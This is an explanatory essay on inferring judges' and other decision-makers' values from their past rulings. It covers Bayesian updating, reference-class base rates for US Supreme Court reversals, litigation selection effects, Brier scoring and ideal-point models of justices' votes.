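# Inferring a decision-maker's unstated values from past decisions and stated reasons

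## What an outside observer can see of a decision

People who depend on a court, a regulator, a committee or a machine-learning system often have to judge what it values, and what it will decide next, without seeing how it deliberates. A lawyer reads a judge's earlier rulings before advising a client to settle. A developer compares a language model's answers across thousands of prompts. Both try to infer what produced the past decisions and use that to predict future ones.

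Several disciplines have built methods for inferring values from decisions. Political scientists place judges on a numerical scale according to which judges vote together. Economists study revealed preference, inferring what people prefer from what they chose over the available alternatives. Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a numerical description of the goal that would explain an agent's behaviour. Here, "values" means what a decision-maker wants or gives weight to, as distinct from what it believes about the facts and how well it reasons.

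### Two explanations of the same rulings

Suppose a judge has decided five employment disputes, all for the employer, and the text of the statute favoured the employer in each. An observer considers two explanations. The employer hypothesis is that the judge favours employers and rules for them with probability 0.9, regardless of the statute's wording. The text hypothesis is that the judge follows the statute and rules with probability 0.9 for the side its wording supports. In each hypothesis, the remaining 0.1 covers factors it leaves out, such as odd facts or a badly argued case.

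| Probability of a ruling for the employer | Text favours the employer | Text favours the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Employer hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Text hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All five cases belong in the left-hand column, where the two rows are the same. If the rulings are independent of one another once a hypothesis is fixed, the whole run has probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, on either hypothesis. An observer who began undecided is still exactly undecided. Five hundred such cases would do no better, because each new ruling multiplies both probabilities by the same number. (Machine-learning researchers have proved far more general versions of this point.)

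The five rulings don't distinguish between the two hypotheses, but they do count against other explanations. A judge who tossed a coin would produce them with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The rulings are roughly 19 times as likely under either hypothesis. A judge who ruled for workers nine times in ten would produce them once in 100,000 tries.

The judge has ruled for the employer in all five earlier cases, but in the sixth the text favours the worker. The chance of a ruling for the employer is 0.9 under the employer hypothesis and 0.1 under the text hypothesis. An observer who gives the two hypotheses equal weight should average them and forecast a 50% chance that the employer wins (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5).

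Say the judge rules for the worker. That ruling had probability 0.1 on the employer hypothesis and 0.9 on the text hypothesis, and the observer's confidence in the text hypothesis should rise from 50% to 90%. The step is an application of Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. In words: take how probable a hypothesis was before the evidence, multiply by how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

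P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the average probability of the evidence under the competing hypotheses, weighted by how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. After the sixth ruling, the probability of the text hypothesis is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For each of the five original rulings that ratio was 1, so they changed nothing. For the sixth it was 9. An observer who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the employer hypothesis would now be at 9 to 4 in favour of the text hypothesis, or about 69%, and a second ruling of the same kind would raise that to about 95%. People who start far apart can therefore end up close together, provided they see informative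 cases.

Bayes' rule divides belief only among the hypotheses the observer has thought of, and in practice this limitation matters more than the arithmetic. Perhaps this judge sides with whoever won in the lower court, and employers won the first five cases there and the worker won the sixth. That explanation fits all six rulings as well as the text hypothesis does. The 90% figure holds only if one of the two original explanations is right.

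### The evidence, and what stays out of sight

An outside observer has three kinds of evidence: the record, stated reasons and base rates. The record is the decision-maker's known decisions and what is known of the situation in each. The situations are as important as the outcomes, because an observer who noted only who won the five employment cases, and not what the statute said, could not have formed the text hypothesis.

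An observer who chooses which details to record is already making assumptions about what the decision-maker cares about. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. observed in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a lawyer describing a contract dispute leaves out his client's white hat because he expects the court to act the same way whatever the client wore on his head. Such omissions are usually safe, but if an unrecorded detail did influence the decision, nobody can discover that later.

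Stated reasons are the explanation a decision-maker gives, before or after deciding. The judge's five opinions would presumably all cite the statute. A judge who follows the text would cite it because it settled the matter, and a judge who favours employers would cite it to support the ruling they already wanted, so the opinions provide little evidence of which kind of judge wrote them. In a case where the text favours the worker, a judge bent on ruling for the employer has to argue around the wording, and the way they do so may reveal that preference.

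A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past decisions, often made by other people. If most judges on the same court follow clear statutory language, an observer has reason to put the text hypothesis above even odds before reading any of this judge's rulings. In Bayes' rule, base rates help set P(H).

The observer cannot see the values, beliefs and reasoning that led from the situation to the decision, and any of these can explain a surprising ruling. Two judges equally committed to the text of the law will disagree if they read an ambiguous clause differently. A judge who overlooks an amendment may reach a result that serves none of the judge's aims. When a group decides, the observer cannot see the bargaining either, and one member may have voted a certain way in exchange for another's concession.

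### Predicting a decision and knowing the values behind it

For many purposes, the observer doesn't need to infer the judge's values. If a lawyer's next ten cases all have a statute favouring the employer, the lawyer can give the employer a 90% chance of winning each one without asking which hypothesis is true. The observer needs to ask when the next case differs from those in the record in a way that makes the hypotheses predict different rulings. The past rate of rulings for employers is then not a reliable guide by itself, and the forecast depends on what the observer thinks the judge was responding to in the earlier cases.

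Lawyers have argued about the worth of prediction for more than a century. Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, defined law as nothing more than "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He argued that people pay lawyers because courts command public force and clients want to know when it might be used against them. He asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man has no interest in axioms, but he does want to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do.

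Holmes thought an observer should look beyond counts of outcomes. He wrote that even under a whimsical despot, people would look for some order in the rulings to help predict them. In courts, he found that order in value judgments. For example, the law protects a person who in good faith gives false and damaging information about a servant. Holmes explained that the free flow of such information has seemed more important than protecting the servant. He thought such judgments lie behind the logical form of legal opinions and are often unconscious. If he was right, judges may be unable to report them, and an observer has to infer them.

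The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he argues against the idea that a statement of legal duty is a forecast of punishment. It makes sense to say that someone had a duty even if he has bribed the court and has no chance of being punished. More fundamentally, people who accept a rule treat a breach as a reason for punishing, while under the predictive theory it is only a sign that punishment will follow. Hart imagined an observer who has watched a traffic signal for some time and reports only that traffic will probably stop when it turns red. This observer misses entirely that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

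Hart granted that such an observer could predict "with a fair measure of success", so his complaint was that the observer lacked understanding, not accuracy. But his example can be extended to a case where understanding also improves prediction. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, an observer who knows only that cars stop at red lights will expect them to stay put. An observer who understands that the drivers are following traffic rules, and that those rules put an officer's signal above a traffic light, will expect them to move. The drivers' own view helps with prediction here because the situation is new.

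A later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, addresses a problem very similar to that of the five employment cases. An adult playing chess and a baby pushing a piece about may make the same legal move, but only the adult is following a rule. Hart held that the difference lies in what surrounds the move, above all in whether the player would justify it by the rule if challenged, and whether he criticises himself and others for breaking the rule. The player need not have consciously thought of the rule at the time. Hart accepted that judges might decide by hunch and choose a rule afterwards as "window dressing", and that tests for this can fail. He thought most judicial decisions are not made this way, but he treated this as evident and counted no cases.

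Even a firm finding that a judge follows the text would not show why the judge does so. Shapiro argues in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that accepting a rule, in Hart's sense, means being disposed to conform to it and to criticise people who do not. It does not require thinking the rule morally good. On this reading, judges might apply the law just to collect their pay. A judge who follows statutes out of conviction and one who follows them for fear of reversal on appeal could produce identical records for decades, and begin to differ only when promoted to a court that no higher court reviews.

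### Why so much of the evidence comes from the US Supreme Court

The United States Supreme Court is such a court, and researchers have studied its decisions more closely than those of any other. It has nine justices, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and who typically serve for life. Most of its cases are appeals that it chooses to hear. A party that lost in a lower court files a petition, and the Court takes the case if four justices vote to hear it. The Court rejects nearly all petitions. U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, a guide from the federal judiciary's administrative office, puts the number accepted at 100 to 150 a year out of more than 7,000, while the Court itself puts it at about 80 out of 5,000 to 7,000.

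Both sides in an accepted case file briefs and then argue in public, usually for half an hour each, though the justices' questions take up much of that time. The justices then meet alone in what they call the conference. The Chief Justice speaks first, followed by the others in order of seniority, and they vote in the same order. One member of the majority then writes the opinion of the Court. Justices who accept the result but not the reasoning may write concurring opinions, and those who reject the result may dissent. Most forecasters predict only whether the Court will affirm the lower court's decision or reverse it in whole or in part. A tie, which can happen when a justice is absent, leaves the lower court's decision in place.

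The Supreme Court is unusually well suited to inferring values from decisions. Nine justices answer the same question on the same papers, and the public learns how each of them voted. When they split five to four, differences between cases cannot explain the split, so the explanation must lie in the justices' values, their beliefs about law and fact, their reasoning, or their dealings with one another. Justices serve long enough to build up long voting records, and published opinions give stated reasons for the votes. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces computational work on judicial votes back to the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have since compared statistical models with legal experts, crowds and language models at forecasting the Court's decisions.

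According to the Supreme Court Historical Society, no outsider enters the conference where the justices discuss and vote on cases, and the vote stays secret until the Court announces its decision. Justice Harry Blackmun defended this privacy because it lets justices say what they initially believe and then find, in discussion, that they were wrong. Researchers therefore count final votes, which may differ from those the justices would have cast alone. U.S. Courts notes that in rare close cases a draft dissent has become the majority opinion because one or more justices switched after reading the drafts.

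The published reasons have been through a similar process. A justice writing a majority opinion has to satisfy the colleagues who voted the same way or risk losing the majority. Kenneth Karst writes in *Conference*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the practice: "The Conference considers, discusses, even negotiates; the Court acts." A sentence in an opinion may express its author's conviction, or it may be there because a fifth justice would not sign without it.

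The way the Court picks its cases also shapes the record. It looks for questions of national significance and for conflicts between lower courts, which seldom disagree over a rule whose application is obvious. Hart's example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. The Court's docket is weighted heavily towards unclear cases like the second. A justice's votes in those cases are good evidence of how that justice chooses when the text leaves room for choice, but much weaker evidence of how they would apply a statute as clear as the one in the employment cases. An observer also cannot assume that the reversal rate in the few cases the Court chose holds for the thousands of petitions it turned away.

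## Choosing the question, the base rate and the score

A forecast needs a question whose answer everyone will agree on once the decision is out. "Will the Supreme Court side with business?" is a poor question because a company can win on a procedural point and lose the argument it cared about. "Will the Court reverse the lower court's judgment, in whole or in part?" is much better, but it still leaves some outcomes unclear. In October Term 2024 (OT2024), the term that began in October 2024, the Court dismissed some cases after deciding that it should not have taken them. It also split 4–4 over a religious charter school in Oklahoma. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a dismissal counts at all and whether a tie counts as affirming.

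Different counting rules give different base rates for the same term. Truscott and Feldman (2025), in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counted 44 reversals in 59 decisions on appeals from the federal circuits, or 75%. They left out dismissals and counted *Trump v. CASA* three times because the decision reversed three appeals courts. Counting it once would give 42 of 57, or 74%. Stiglitz, who left out the Court's emergency docket, counted 41 of 56, or 73%.

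The Court also reverses some lower courts without full briefing or argument, a practice called summary reversal. *Bonus 232*, a June 2026 issue of a newsletter about the Court, counted eight of these so far in OT2025, up from two the term before and none the term before that. Adding the eight to Stiglitz's 41 reversals out of 56 would raise the rate to 77%. That rate would mislead anyone forecasting an argued case, because summary reversals are reversals by definition and the Court has already chosen not to decide the argued case that way.

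### Starting from the class

After settling the question, the forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past decisions that supplies the base rate, and only then considers what is special about this case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended roughly this order in 1979. They had noticed that people predicting how a project will go concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called predicting from a project's details the inside view, and predicting from the results of similar projects the outside view.

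Their best-known example came from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school curriculum. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them was an expert on curricula, and when someone asked him about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own guess. The team finished eight years later. A plan describes one way for things to go right, and nobody on the team could have listed the many possible causes of delay. Those causes had already affected how long the earlier teams took, so an estimate based on those teams would have allowed for them.

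Similarly, lawyers on each side can explain in detail why the Court should agree with them, and usually one side turns out to be wrong. Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments on world events, reported that the best forecasters tended to begin with the outside view and adjust from there. This doesn't by itself show that the habit made them good forecasters.

Bayes' rule can be used to adjust the base rate for evidence from the case itself. If 71% of comparable cases ended in reversal, the odds of reversal are about 2.4 to 1. If the justices then question the side seeking reversal harshly, and such questioning is twice as common in cases the Court goes on to affirm, the odds fall by half, to about 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 55%. But if the base rate came only from cases with harsh questioning, it already reflects that evidence, and adjusting it again would count the evidence twice.

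### Every case belongs to many classes

A Supreme Court appeal from the Fifth Circuit over a pollution rule can be grouped with all Supreme Court cases, recent ones, those from the Fifth Circuit or those about the environment, and each class has its own base rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these classes the reference class problem, and no formula solves it.

The longest reference class comes from Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, which counts 16,718 cases affirmed and 11,291 reversed between 1816 and 2015, an affirmance rate of 60%. An observer relying on that rate would have expected the Court to affirm in OT2024, when it reversed in 73% of cases and 328 of 501 individual votes were for reversal. In shorter, more recent reference classes, reversal is more common than affirmance. Katz and colleagues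 put the reversal rate at 63% over the 35 terms before they wrote. *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, compiled by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, gives 71% from OT2007 onwards.

| Past cases available before OT2024 | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| All cases, 1816–2015 | 40% |
| The 35 terms up to about 2015 | 63% |
| OT2007 to OT2023 | 71% |
| Fourth Circuit cases only, OT2014 to OT2023 | 59% |

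Katz and colleagues tested how much of the past to use. A rule that guesses the more common outcome in all earlier cases would still predict affirmance today, though it had done badly for 50 years. They estimated that it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change its guess. A rule that used only the previous ten terms was right in about 67.5% of cases across the two centuries. But they chose ten terms because that window worked nearly best on those same two centuries, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

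Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. The bottom row of the table rests on 32 cases, 19 of which the Court reversed. A forecaster who used that row would have expected the Fourth Circuit to do better than most courts in OT2024, but the Court reversed it in all eight of its cases. If every case had a 71% chance of reversal, a court with eight cases would be reversed in all of them about 6% of the time. With 13 circuits, an unusual streak in at least one of them is not very surprising.

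One compromise is to treat the broad class as a fixed number of extra cases. Suppose a forecaster counts the 71% rate as 20 cases, 14.2 of them reversals, and adds the Fourth Circuit's eight reversals in eight cases. The estimated chance of reversal in the circuit's next case is then (14.2 + 8) / 28, or 79%, rather than the 100% implied by its own record. The choice of 20 is a judgment, but the forecaster can test on earlier terms whether a larger or smaller number would have predicted better.

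The choice of reference class matters little when the plausible classes give similar rates. Here the rates range from 40% to 71%, so the forecaster needs a reason to prefer one class. The way cases come before the Court provides a good reason.

### How cases get into the record

For much of the nineteenth century the Court had to hear most appeals, and Congress didn't give it wide control over its docket until 1925. Stiglitz explains that the justices seldom think a case is worth their time if they believe the lower court got it right, so they are more likely to take one where they suspect a mistake. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, offers a similar explanation for why petitioners, who ask for review, have historically won 66% of the time or more. The 40% rate therefore comes partly from years when the Court heard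 a different mix of cases, so a modern forecaster has good reason to set it aside.

Suppose an appeals court issues 1,000 rulings, and the Supreme Court would reverse 50 of them if it reviewed them all. It reviews ten that seem doubtful and reverses seven. The reversal rate is 70% among the reviewed cases but would be 5% across all the rulings. The 70% is the right number for forecasting the next case the Court takes, but it is a poor measure of how often the appeals court errs. It also doesn't show that the justices like to reverse rulings, because a justice who would uphold 95% of the appeals court's rulings could still vote to reverse in most of the cases the Court takes.

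Parties also filter disputes before a judge rules. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that lopsided disputes tend to settle and close ones tend to go to trial. In their model, as Klerman and Lee (2025) describe it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, each dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the law. The plaintiff wins if the point is past a threshold, and otherwise the defendant wins. Both sides know the threshold but can only estimate where their dispute lies.

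Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, and D the defendant's estimate of that same chance. J is the sum at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. The plaintiff won't accept less than a trial is worth, and the defendant won't pay more than a trial would cost. No settlement can satisfy both when

P − D > (C − S) / J

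If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than settling, they go to trial only when their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Klerman and Lee show that the same disagreement about the facts produces a large gap between these estimates only when the dispute is near the threshold for the plaintiff to win. Suppose the plaintiff places the dispute exactly on the threshold and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the parties' errors) below. Their estimates are then 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the dispute two standard deviations below the threshold and the defendant places it three below, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

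Trials therefore cluster around the threshold, with about as many on one side as on the other. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs' win rate would tend towards 50% whatever the legal standard, provided both sides had the same amount at stake. If the defendant has more to lose, as a doctor with a reputation to protect may, their model predicts that plaintiffs will win fewer than half of trials.

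This makes it hard to infer a judge's values from win rates. Suppose a judge starts interpreting the law more generously to employees. Lawyers notice, and employers settle the disputes they would now lose. The cases that still reach trial are close under the new interpretation, so employees win about half of them, as before. Priest and Klein concluded that observers could infer nothing about the legal standard from plaintiffs' win rates at trial.

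After reviewing four decades of research, Klerman and Lee think this conclusion is wrong in many settings, though they accept that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. Some of the best evidence for selection comes from David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman found another test in thirteenth-century private prosecutions, where judges stopped honouring settlements and began taking jury verdicts in settled cases too. Juries convicted 82% of defendants in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. Tried cases were weaker than settled ones in the malpractice study but stronger in the prosecutions, so an observer can't assume even the direction in which selection has pushed a win rate.

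The 50% prediction has had less support, since nearly all studies find some other rate. Joel Waldfogel did find win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial, but rates far from 50% where many did. Klerman and Lee put the share of American disputes that settle at closer to two-thirds. Priest and Klein had supposed it was about 99% because only about 1% reached trial, but judges dispose of many other cases on written motions. At the lower settlement rate, selection leaves some information in the win rate. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected workers to bring weaker discrimination suits in recessions, when new jobs are hard to find. Plaintiffs' win rate did fall in recessions, whereas it would have stayed the same if selection had removed all differences in the strength of suits.

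An observer comparing win rates also has to consider who brings the cases. Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, examined more than 200,000 federal civil suits and found that suits by individuals went to trial more often and succeeded less often than suits by companies. Their explanation is that individuals vary more than companies in how burdensome they find litigation, so those who sue include more people willing to press a weak claim. A judge who treated individuals and companies alike could therefore have a record that looks hostile to individuals.

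### Scoring the forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome the forecaster thought more likely is the one that happened. Someone who knew no law and guessed reversal every time in OT2024 would have predicted 65.5% of the votes and 73% of the cases correctly. An expert who predicted 70% of that term's cases correctly would have done worse. From 1816 to 2015, the same 70% accuracy would have been ten points better than always guessing that the Court would affirm.

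Accuracy also ignores how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes this into account. Write the forecast as a probability p, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is the squared gap between them, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

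Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

In OT2024 the justices cast 328 votes to reverse and 173 to affirm. A forecaster who always gives reversal a probability of 100% loses nothing on each vote to reverse and one point on each vote to affirm, for an average score of 173/501, or about 0.35. A forecaster who always says 65.5%, the share of votes that were to reverse, loses 0.119 on each vote to reverse and 0.429 on each vote to affirm, for an average of about 0.23.

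| Forecast of reversal for every vote | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.5% | 0.345 |
| 65.5% | 65.5% | 0.226 |
| 57% | 65.5% | 0.233 |
| 50% | no prediction | 0.250 |

The 65.5% forecast has an unfair advantage because nobody knew that rate until the term was over. A real forecaster has to use the rate from earlier terms. The 57% in the table is the share of votes that were for reversal in the 35 terms before Katz and colleagues wrote, as they reported it, and it would have scored only slightly worse. A badly chosen reference class worsens the score more. On the 56 cases of OT2024, forecasting the rate since OT2007 (71%) every time scores about 0.20. Forecasting the rate since 1816 (40%) scores about 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

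The algebra behind these numbers also shows why the Brier score encourages honesty. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

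Scoring by accuracy gives no such encouragement. Suppose a forecaster can sort the OT2024 votes into two equal groups, with 80% for reversal in one and 51% in the other. This would help a lawyer decide whether to settle. But reversal is the better guess in both groups, so the forecaster's accuracy is 65.5%, the same as always guessing reversal. The Brier score does improve, from 0.226 when forecasting the base rate for every vote to 0.205 when forecasting each group's own rate. Someone who wants only high accuracy has no reason to learn the difference between the groups and can predict reversal every time.

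Calibration is a separate measure of how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Stiglitz sorts forecasts into ten bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compares the average forecast in each band with how often the event happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band, is the expected calibration error. The 56 cases would average fewer than six per band, so he uses three bands for them. The 501 votes provide less information than 501 independent votes would, because justices voting on the same case respond to the same facts and arguments.

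A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. A forecast of 65.5% for every vote in OT2024 would have been perfectly calibrated in hindsight, but it would not have shown which votes were likely to go the other way. The forecaster who sorted the votes into groups of 80% and 51% was equally well calibrated and knew more. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

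The distinction affects how much we can learn from a forecasting model about the selection of cases. Observed win rates are an imperfect test of Priest and Klein's theory, because a 50% win rate could come from close cases or from an even mix of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz therefore looked at the probabilities his model gave for OT2024. They clustered somewhat above 50%, with an average of about 65% and very few near 0. He reads this as broad support for the theory, after allowing for the Court's preference for reviewing doubtful rulings. But the model made its forecasts after oral argument, long after the parties had decided not to settle. The probabilities also describe the model's uncertainty, which may be greater than that of lawyers who had worked on the case for years, so a case the model puts at 60% may have looked like a near-certain win to them.

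## Placing judges on a scale from their votes

A base rate gives the same forecast for all nine justices, even though some pairs vote together far more often than others. In 1941 the American political scientist C. Herman Pritchett observed that the justices had the same facts and roughly similar legal training, yet came to different conclusions. He looked at which justices dissented together between 1939 and 1941. Most justices fell into two groups, and all but two of them dissented only with members of their own group. The groups matched the justices' reputations as liberals or conservatives.

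If the justices had disagreed only because each occasionally misread the law at random, the dissenters would have been a different mix each time. Some lasting difference between the justices had to explain the two groups, and political scientists have argued ever since about what it is.

### Why justices disagree in regular ways

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth are the best-known defenders of the attitudinal model, which holds that justices vote for the policies they prefer. Bartels (2009) summarises the reasoning that nothing stops justices from doing so, because they never face voters and no higher court reviews their work. Segal and Spaeth tested the model on justices who had dissented from a landmark decision. If precedent binds justices, those dissenters should have followed the decision in later cases even though they thought it wrong, but most kept voting against it.

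The legal model holds that justices decide by the facts, the text of the law and precedent. Under this model, a justice who reads statutes literally will still often disagree with one who reads them in light of their purpose, and in much the same way each time, even if neither cares about the policy at stake. The model can also account for the stubborn dissenters, since a justice who believes a precedent rests on a misreading of the Constitution has a legal reason not to follow it.

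According to the strategic model, justices want certain policies but will compromise to win a colleague's vote or to keep Congress from overriding their decisions. Paul Wahlbeck, James Spriggs and Forrest Maltzman found evidence of bargaining in Justice William Brennan's papers. Justices writing majority opinions circulated 2.8 drafts on average, and about 20% more when losing one vote would have ended their majority than when the Court was unanimous. This shows that justices negotiate over wording, but it is weaker evidence that negotiation changes many votes.

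### How votes alone produce an order

A hypothetical court of three justices, Ames, Birch and Cole, splits two to one in 100 cases. Ames dissents in 48 of them, Cole in 47 and Birch in five. If the justices stand in a line and each case divides the line at one point, the justice in the middle can never be alone. Birch rarely is, so an observer can place Birch in the middle without knowing what any of the cases were about.

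Ideal-point models do the same for many justices at once and allow for exceptions. They come from educational testing, where a student's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. For a court, the justice takes the place of the student and the case takes the place of the question:

P(vote to reverse) = Φ(βθ − α)

Here θ (theta) is the justice's ideal point, their position on the scale, while α and β (alpha and beta) describe the case. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which turns any number into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number, so Φ(0) is 50%.

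Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, derive the formula from a simple theory of voting. Suppose that affirming would put the law at point a on the line and reversing would put it at point r. Justices dislike an outcome more the further it lies from their own position, in proportion to the squared distance, and some random noise also affects the vote. A justice votes to reverse when

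(θ − a)² − (θ − r)² + noise > 0

Multiplying out the squares gives 2(r − a)θ − (r² − a²) + noise, so β is 2(r − a) and α is r² − a². (Martin and Quinn give α the opposite sign, which makes no practical difference.) A justice halfway between a and r is equally likely to vote either way.

If a is −0.25 and r is 0.25, then β is 1 and α is 0. The first row of the table gives the chance that each of three justices votes to reverse in a case with these values, and the other rows give the chances for different cases.

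| Case | Justice at θ = −2 | Justice at θ = 0 | Justice at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, α = 0 | 2% | 50% | 93% |
| β = 1, α = −1.5 | 31% | 93% | over 99% |
| β = −1, α = 0 | 98% | 50% | 7% |
| β = 0, α = −0.5 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Lowering α makes every justice more likely to reverse. A negative β swaps the two ends of the scale, as happens when the lower court's ruling leaned the other way. When β is 0, the justices' positions don't affect their votes, so the votes in that case provide no information about those positions.

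The analyst knows only the votes, and estimates θ, α and β together by looking for values that make those votes probable. Several sets of values always fit equally well. Changing the sign of every justice's θ and every case's β leaves each product βθ, and therefore every probability, unchanged. In the three-justice court, the orders Ames–Birch–Cole and Cole–Birch–Ames fit equally well. Doubling every θ and halving every β makes no difference either. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the analyst can add a constant to every θ and adjust each α to compensate.

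So the analyst has to choose which end of the scale is liberal and which is conservative. Martin and Quinn did so by giving the model a starting expectation for nine justices with clear reputations, such as −3 for William O. Douglas, a famous liberal, and 2.5 for Antonin Scalia, a famous conservative. They set everyone else's at zero.

Unanimous cases don't help put the justices in order. If all nine vote to reverse, a low enough α makes that vote nearly certain wherever the justices stand, so every order fits. Martin and Quinn left these cases out. They also suspected that unanimity often comes from concern for the Court's legitimacy, which their model does not cover. The scores therefore describe how justices vote in divided cases, and two justices at opposite ends of the scale may agree in many other cases.

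### Letting the scores drift

Martin and Quinn applied the model to 3,450 divided cases from 1953 to 1999, in which 29 justices took part. They first gave each justice a single position for the whole period. Douglas was furthest left, at −6.66, and Clarence Thomas was furthest right, at 3.88. The estimates were most precise for justices near the middle, because more cases divided the Court there.

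A fixed position assumes that nobody changes in decades on the bench. Estimating each term separately makes the opposite assumption, that last year's votes are no guide to this year's, and leaves few cases for each estimate. Martin and Quinn took a middle course, in which a justice's position each term is the previous term's position plus a random step:

θ this term ~ Normal(θ last term, 0.1)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and 0.1 is the variance of the step. The typical step is the square root of the variance, about 0.3, and ten such steps add up to a typical move of about 1. A variance of zero would keep each justice's position fixed, while a very large one would make the estimate for each term nearly independent of the last. Martin and Quinn chose 0.1 themselves (and 0.001 for Douglas, whose extreme position and few late cases made him hard to place). They report that several justices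 still moved clearly when the variance was reduced to 0.01. They have since extended the scores back to the October 1937 term and forward to the October 2024 term.

The drifting model correctly classified 76% of decisions, compared with 74% for fixed positions and 63% for guessing reversal every time. These figures are not forecasts, because Martin and Quinn had estimated the model from the same votes. The model also has a separate α and β for every case, and nobody knows these values until the Court has decided the case.

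Ideal points are more useful for predicting which justices will vote together than which side will win. Nine justices can split in 510 ways, counting which side votes to reverse. If they always divided according to their order on the scale, only 16 of those splits would be possible, because there are eight places to divide the order and either side could vote to reverse. A forecaster who knows the order can rule out most splits, but needs information about the case itself to predict where the justices will divide and which side will vote to reverse.

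### Measures that do not use the votes

A score built from votes cannot explain those votes. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) gives the example of a Judge X whom researchers call conservative because she casts conservative votes. If the researchers then say she casts those votes because she is conservative, they have only used her votes to predict her votes. Using last term's score to predict this term's votes avoids this circularity and may forecast them well, but it does not show why she votes as she does. To test whether ideology drives votes, researchers need a measure of ideology that is not based on votes.

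Segal and Albert Cover used newspaper editorials to score Supreme Court nominees. They had readers judge how editorials described each nominee before confirmation, then averaged the judgments, counting "liberal" as 1, "moderate" as 0.5 and "conservative" as 0. In their 1989 study, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with justices' later votes in civil liberties cases (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). For the 29 justices whom Martin and Quinn studied, the correlation was 0.60 in civil liberties cases and only 0.33 in cases about federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government. Martin and Quinn's own fixed scores had higher correlations, 0.83 and 0.60, but the comparison favours them because they summarise votes from the same years.

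Editorial writers sometimes guessed wrong. They rated John Marshall Harlan at 0.875, slightly more liberal than Earl Warren at 0.75, but Harlan's votes put him at 1.53 on Martin and Quinn's fixed scale and Warren's put him at −1.41. Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun both received 0.115 but ended up far apart. A Segal–Cover score also stays the same for a justice's whole career. Pre-confirmation editorials focus more on civil rights than on tax law. In an earlier work also called *Measuring Political Preferences*, Epstein and Mershon (1996) advised researchers to use the scores only for justices' overall voting in civil liberties cases.

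Few newspapers write editorials about nominees to lower courts. For federal appeals judges, the Judicial Common Space instead uses the scores of the politicians who appointed them. By custom, senators from the president's party have a strong say over vacancies in their own state. If one home-state senator belongs to that party, the judge gets that senator's score, and if both do, the judge gets their average. If neither does, the judge gets the president's score. For example, if both senators belong to the president's party and score 0.3 and 0.1, the judge gets 0.2, even if the president scores 0.5. The politicians' scores come mainly from votes in Congress. For Supreme Court justices, the Judicial Common Space converts Martin–Quinn scores, which are based on the justices' own votes, to the same scale.

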